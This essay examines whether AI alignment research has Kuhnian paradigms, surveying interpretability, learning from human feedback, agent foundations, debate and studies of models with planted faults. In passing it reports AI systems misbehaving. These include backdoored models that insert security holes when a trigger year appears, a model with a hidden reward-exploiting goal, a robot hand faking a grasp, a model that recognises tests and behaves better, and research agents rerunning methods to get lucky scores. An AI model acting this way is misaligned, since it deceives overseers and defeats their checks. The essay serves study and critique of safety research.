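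Some of this fits Masterman's complaint about techniques that become fashionable before anyone has checked them. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the Google DeepMind team said it had spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity without learning much about whether the method was useful. But the same researchers designed tests that could prove them wrong, published the results and changed their plans, whereas astrologers could not learn from a failed forecast in this way.

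Curve detectors and the circuits that followed are fairly good exemplars, at least for small parts of a network. Sparse autoencoders have given researchers plenty of puzzles, but too many of these were about the autoencoders themselves rather than the networks they were used to study.

### Sharkey's case against "preparadigmatic"

*Zoom In* described interpretability as pre-paradigmatic because researchers had no shared way to judge the work. Some wanted a benchmark, others wanted to study whether explanations helped users, and Olah and colleagues proposed judging it by the standards of natural science. Sharkey (2025) argues in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* that mechanistic interpretability has always had a paradigm, which it took from computational neuroscience and connectionism, the use of artificial neural networks to study thinking.

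Sharkey lists ideas and methods that the area inherited. The ideas include that networks represent things and that a representation can be spread over many neurons. As for methods, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found out in 1959 what a neuron in a cat's brain responds to by showing the cat different patterns. Researchers do much the same when they look for the photographs that most excite an artificial neuron. Neuroscientists also burn or cool parts of a brain to see what stops working.

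Within this paradigm, Sharkey describes two "waves", or small paradigms. In the first, from about 2012 to 2021, researchers only had to show that networks contain structure people can understand. Neurons with several meanings caused a crisis, and superposition and sparse autoencoders began the second wave in 2022. He thinks a second crisis began in 2025. Nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature, large autoencoders split features that small ones keep whole, and results on practical tasks are mixed. His team is trying to split a network's weights, rather than its activity, into components that add up to the original weights, with only a few needed for any one input. He does not yet claim that this is a third wave.

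Sharkey defines a paradigm as a set of concepts, methods and standards, so his argument is about the disciplinary matrix. The argument could be entirely correct without showing that the area has an exemplar, although both of the waves he describes contain candidates.

The historical claim is partly right. Olah and colleagues said that several of their arguments for curve detectors used classic methods from visual neuroscience. But one reader with a background in neuroscience objected that interfering with a part to see what changes is the most basic experiment in nearly every science. Another reader asked why Sharkey had left out the rest of the research on explaining machine learning.

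Sharkey's own history of interpretability also raises a problem. Neuroscientists had known since perhaps 1998 that a single neuron can respond to several different things, but he says interpretability researchers failed to import the idea, which brought on their first crisis. People trained as neuroscientists would probably have expected such neurons. On Kuhn's account a paradigm belongs to a group, and people can borrow or rediscover a group's ideas without belonging to it. Sharkey allows that interpretability may well be pre-paradigmatic if we treat it as part of machine learning, where its researchers have had to fight for recognition.

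Adam Shai suggested that people who call the area pre-paradigmatic usually mean that it has no *good* paradigm. Sharkey largely agreed, and doubted that the choice of word much affected what researchers should do. *Mech interp lacks good paradigms* supports the complaint with a comparison to microprocessors, which engineers understand completely. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording disabled the transistors of a simulated chip one at a time, and found that disabling some of them stopped *Donkey Kong* from starting but not other games. Those transistors do some simple operation that the game happens to need, so it would be a mistake to call them the *Donkey Kong* transistors. Experiments that interfere with a language model can mislead researchers in the same way.

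The word "crisis" is also questionable. In Kuhn's account, a crisis happens to people whose methods used to succeed consistently. Tracing circuits has a modest record of success, but sparse autoencoders were promising and had not yet built up such a record when the bad results arrived. Those results look more like a disappointment than like the problems of Newtonian physics around 1900.

### Learning from human feedback

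In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which it is hard to write down a score. People watched pairs of short clips and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. From about 900 of these choices, a second network learned to predict which clip people would prefer, and the robot trained to please that network. If the predictor gives two clips the scores r₁ and r₂, the chance that a person prefers the first is:

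1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If the scores are 2 and 1, the chance is about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the choices people made.

In 2020, OpenAI researchers replaced the clips with pairs of summaries, and in 2022 with pairs of answers to users' instructions. In 2023, Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization, or DPO, which trains the model on people's choices without a separate network to predict them. Each group treated its problem as another case of learning from comparisons and adapted the method to fit. By then, researchers with no special interest in alignment were also using the method at companies and universities, so outsiders accept it as a way to train models.

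Training on human feedback raises a puzzle that appeared in the earliest experiments. A simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only looked as if it was grasping. Language models do something similar when they tell users what they want to hear. Better training methods can reduce this, but researchers who doubt that human approval is a safe guide for a very capable system would not count them as a solution.

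### Theorems in agent foundations

Agent foundations has no experiments to compare with these, so the question is whether anyone builds on its proofs. In 2014, Mihály Bárász and colleagues, several of them connected with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studied two programs that play the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by cheating, but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. Each program can read the other's code and cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. It looks as if each would wait forever for the other.

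By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. The theorem applies to the statement "both programs cooperate". If that statement is provable, each program will find the proof that the other cooperates, and so will cooperate. The programs can prove this conditional by reading each other's code, so the statement is provable and they both cooperate.

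These programs had unlimited time to search for proofs. Andrew Critch later proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs that can search only proofs up to a certain length, and used it to get the same cooperation. His result extends a solved problem, and anyone who knows the logic can check both results, though few people who train language models would say that they depend on either.

Research on switching agents off has developed differently. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues listed the properties they wanted in an agent that accepts correction and showed that their own proposals lacked some of them. Other researchers took up this problem more than any proposed solution to it. In 2024, the philosopher Elliott Thornley made the problem more exact with theorems about when an agent will try to stop people from pressing its off switch. He proposed agents that have no preference between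 being switched off sooner and later, and he and others then trained simple agents of this kind in small simulated worlds. This work is still recent, but it may become a line of puzzle-solving.

Agent foundations has theorems that later work extends, though these lines of work are short and a few people wrote most of them. Its researchers mainly share a set of questions and the belief that someone must answer them before very capable systems arrive.

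### Overseeing systems that know more than we do

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method of scalable oversight in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a weaker judge decides between them. In a test with handwritten digits, the debaters saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels, and the judge saw only the six pixels they revealed. The judge was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% when the six pixels were chosen at random.

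Researchers soon found that a dishonest debater can make an argument so long that neither side can point to the faulty step, even if both know there is one. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras described a new form of debate and proved that, under certain assumptions, it avoids this weakness. Others tried debates about stories the judge had not read, and found that the judge did better with the debates than without them. The original proposal therefore gave researchers a pattern to copy and a definite fault to repair. However, the proofs rely on assumptions about the judge and the problem being debated that may not hold elsewhere, and the experiments use questions whose answers somebody already knows.

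The same is true of another approach. In 2023, OpenAI researchers trained strong models on answers from weaker ones, some of them wrong, to imitate people supervising something cleverer than they are. Suppose the weak model gets 60% right, and the strong model would get 80% if trained on correct answers. If it gets 75% when trained on the weak model's answers, it has recovered three-quarters of the gap. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) treats this as a case of scalable oversight and reports that AI agents outperformed human researchers at it. The puzzle is well defined because the experimenters have the correct answers and keep them from the strong model, but people supervising a system that knows more than they do would not have those answers.

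### Models with planted faults

The fifth group trains models to misbehave. In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert security holes when it said 2024. The usual safety training did not remove the behaviour. The group's pattern is to plant a known fault and test whether a method can find or remove it.

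Samuel Marks and colleagues used the pattern in 2025 to pose a problem that people could solve. They gave a model a hidden goal, which was to get high scores by exploiting known biases in the systems that grade language models, and asked four teams to find it. Three teams found it, and the fourth, which could talk to the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not. Sparse autoencoders helped to find the goal, which is one of the better results in their favour. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the Google DeepMind team describes this exercise as a test of exactly what interpretability is for, and mentions later work that gave open models a tendency to behave differently under testing.

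A planted fault is a puzzle in nearly the literal sense because, as with a jigsaw, somebody has made sure that it has a solution. This makes planted faults a fair way to compare methods, but a fault that nobody planted comes with no such assurance. A goal that a model developed on its own might be hidden differently, or the model might have nothing as definite as a goal.

| Community | Candidate exemplar | Later work on its pattern | Puzzle it now sets | Outsiders' view |
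|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic interpretability | Curve detectors (2020) | Circuits in language models | Find features that do not depend on the analyst's settings | Some accept small circuits; many doubt autoencoders |
| Learning from human feedback | The backflip (2017) | Summaries, instructions, DPO | Stop models from pleasing people at the expense of the task | They accept it as a training method |
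| Agent foundations | Programs that cooperate by proof (2014) | Proofs of limited length | Describe an agent that lets people switch it off | They can check the proofs but doubt their relevance |
| Scalable oversight | Debate about a hidden digit (2018) | Debates about stories; new rules for debate | Stop debaters from hiding a faulty step | The proofs hold under their assumptions; real judges are another matter |
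| Models with planted faults | Finding a hidden goal (2025) | Other planted behaviours | Find faults with less access and fewer clues | They can verify the answer but not that natural faults are alike |

The column on outsiders is the roughest, since nobody seems to have surveyed them. Learning from human feedback has the strongest case in the table for having an exemplar, and agent foundations probably has the weakest.

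### Ten failures as puzzles

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether AI agents could do some alignment research on their own. They chose ten failures that public tests can measure. Three are deception, privacy violations and concealing uncertainty. In the other seven, a model agrees with a user's mistaken belief (sycophancy), carries out a disguised harmful request (jailbreaks), obeys instructions hidden in a document (prompt injection), does harm to gain an advantage it does not need (power seeking), makes claims that its source does not support (hallucination), lets a person's demographic group influence what it writes (social bias) or exploits a stand-in for what the user wants (reward hacking).

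For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed ways to train a small open model, and tried them for up to 48 hours. Chen and colleagues scored a method by the fraction of the gap to a perfect result that it closed, so a rise from 0.6 to 0.8 would score one half. They combined the test scores for each failure with a geometric mean, so a method that closed half the gap on two tests and none on the third would get zero. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general ability.

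The leading method for each of the ten failures also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and, in nearly every case, to open-ended conversations.

Twenty-eight people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours on ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the people closed 20%. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's abilities.

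Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents. The people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 noisy attempts. Researchers at leading laboratories, with more time and equipment, might also have done better. Chen and colleagues later retitled the study *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, dropping the word "reliably". In the first version, they also wrote that an objective benchmark decides whether a fix works. In the later one, they refer only to tests specified in advance, which is more accurate because other language models grade some of the tests.

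These are well-defined puzzles. Everyone knows beforehand what counts as success, and a failed attempt counts against the method. More than one study has worked on such puzzles. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) had already built an agent to reduce sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreaks.

The agents also worked rather like people with exemplars. On power seeking, 95% of their methods used preference optimization, mostly DPO, and on sycophancy 98% built on one earlier approach from the literature. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review in a trial on sycophancy, the share of the gap the agents closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though the researchers ran each version only once. The agents may have copied published solutions because they were instructed to read about them, so this is better evidence that the literature contains usable model solutions than that a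 human community learns from them.

This work lacks the kind of explanation that Kuhn expected of a mature field. The agents mostly improved by trying many things and keeping the best. Their methods grew more complicated over time, but among methods from the same stage of a run, the complicated ones were hardly better and sometimes worse. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, and in most of those cases the agent had rerun the same method hoping for a luckier score. Much of this resembles what Kuhn called a craft, though its measurements are unusually good.

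### Are the solved problems too small?

A critic could accept every row of the table and still say that none of these problems is the one the field exists to solve. People started worrying about alignment because they feared that a system more capable than its makers would pursue goals they did not intend, not because a small model flatters its users.

Exemplars always cover less than the whole subject, though. Newton's successors could use his simplified solutions because they agreed that a real pendulum or the moon was the same kind of problem with more detail. Alignment researchers do not agree that getting a model to stop deceiving people in tests is a simple case of getting what they want from a very capable model.

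Chen and colleagues have a partial reply. In another experiment, they used one current model, Claude Sonnet 5, to train an early version of a slightly more capable one, Claude Opus 4.8. With about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the released model. However, the early version had already had some alignment training, and the score covers only the ten failures. Chen and colleagues did not test whether such gains survive long training on other tasks, and they point out that agents can't work on a failure that is too new or rare for anyone to have a test for it.

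Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues describe a worse possibility in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). Alignment research includes vague tasks that people find hard to check, such as judging whether all the evidence together shows that a system is safe. If automated researchers make mistakes on these tasks that neither people nor other agents notice, developers may be confident that a system is safe when it is not. Chen and colleagues accept the point and chose their ten failures partly to avoid this problem. Success on such failures therefore shows that some groups have exemplars, but we can infer little from it about the vague tasks that Bowkis and colleagues describe.

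### Making something safe

People can use an exemplar without being curious about nature, so the objection that alignment researchers, unlike Kuhn's scientists, want to build something matters less here than it seems to. For example, after wind destroyed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in 1940, engineers learned to test models of suspension bridges in wind tunnels, and later designers learned from both the failure and the tests.

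Some alignment researchers are curious in any case. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) says the area aims mainly at a scientific understanding of models. The Google DeepMind team has since moved away from that aim. Its favourite example shows why, because researchers repaired a test with only a rough idea of what was happening inside the model. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's rate of misbehaviour had fallen to zero, apparently because it had become good at recognising tests. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activity that corresponded to this recognition. When they subtracted that direction, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time.

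*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that if researchers judge interpretability by such results, only work that beats simpler methods will survive, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model better. This is a fair worry about the long run, but researchers who aim at understanding can also spend years on the wrong measurements, as the history of sparse autoencoders shows.

The engineering aim has a bigger effect on which problems researchers can leave unsolved. Astronomers could leave Mercury's motion unexplained for decades because Newton's theory still worked very well for nearly everything else, but an AI developer cannot set aside a model's rare tendency to sabotage in the same way. A school of alignment research could therefore be healthy by Kuhn's standards without having produced anything safe.

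### Choosing problems because they are urgent

In the last chapter of *Structure*, Kuhn wrote that scientists, unlike engineers and many doctors, need not take on urgent problems that they lack the tools to solve. He added that social scientists often defend their choice of problem by its importance to society, which natural scientists almost never do. He expected natural scientists to solve problems faster.

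Alignment researchers mostly choose their subject for its urgency. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a Google DeepMind team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and especially values work that would help if very capable AI arrives in two to five years. One reader asked what would have become of Newton or Darwin if they had considered only plans they expected to work within ten years, and suggested that nobody can say in advance how the most important discoveries will be useful.

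But urgency need not decide which problem a researcher works on each day. The DeepMind team starts from a distant aim, such as stopping future models from behaving differently under testing, and then looks for a related task that it can measure on a model it already has, preferably one that suits its skills. Kuhn's scientists choose problems to suit their tools in much the same way. His warning applies better to someone who works on the hardest part of alignment with no idea how to begin.

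The team also thinks that frequent feedback would be worthwhile even if very capable AI were 20 years away. When today's models offer only very poor substitutes for the real problem, it usually recommends waiting for better models. The eighteenth-century mathematicians who could not derive the moon's motion lost only time by waiting for a better method, but if alignment researchers wait, somebody may build very capable AI before they find one.
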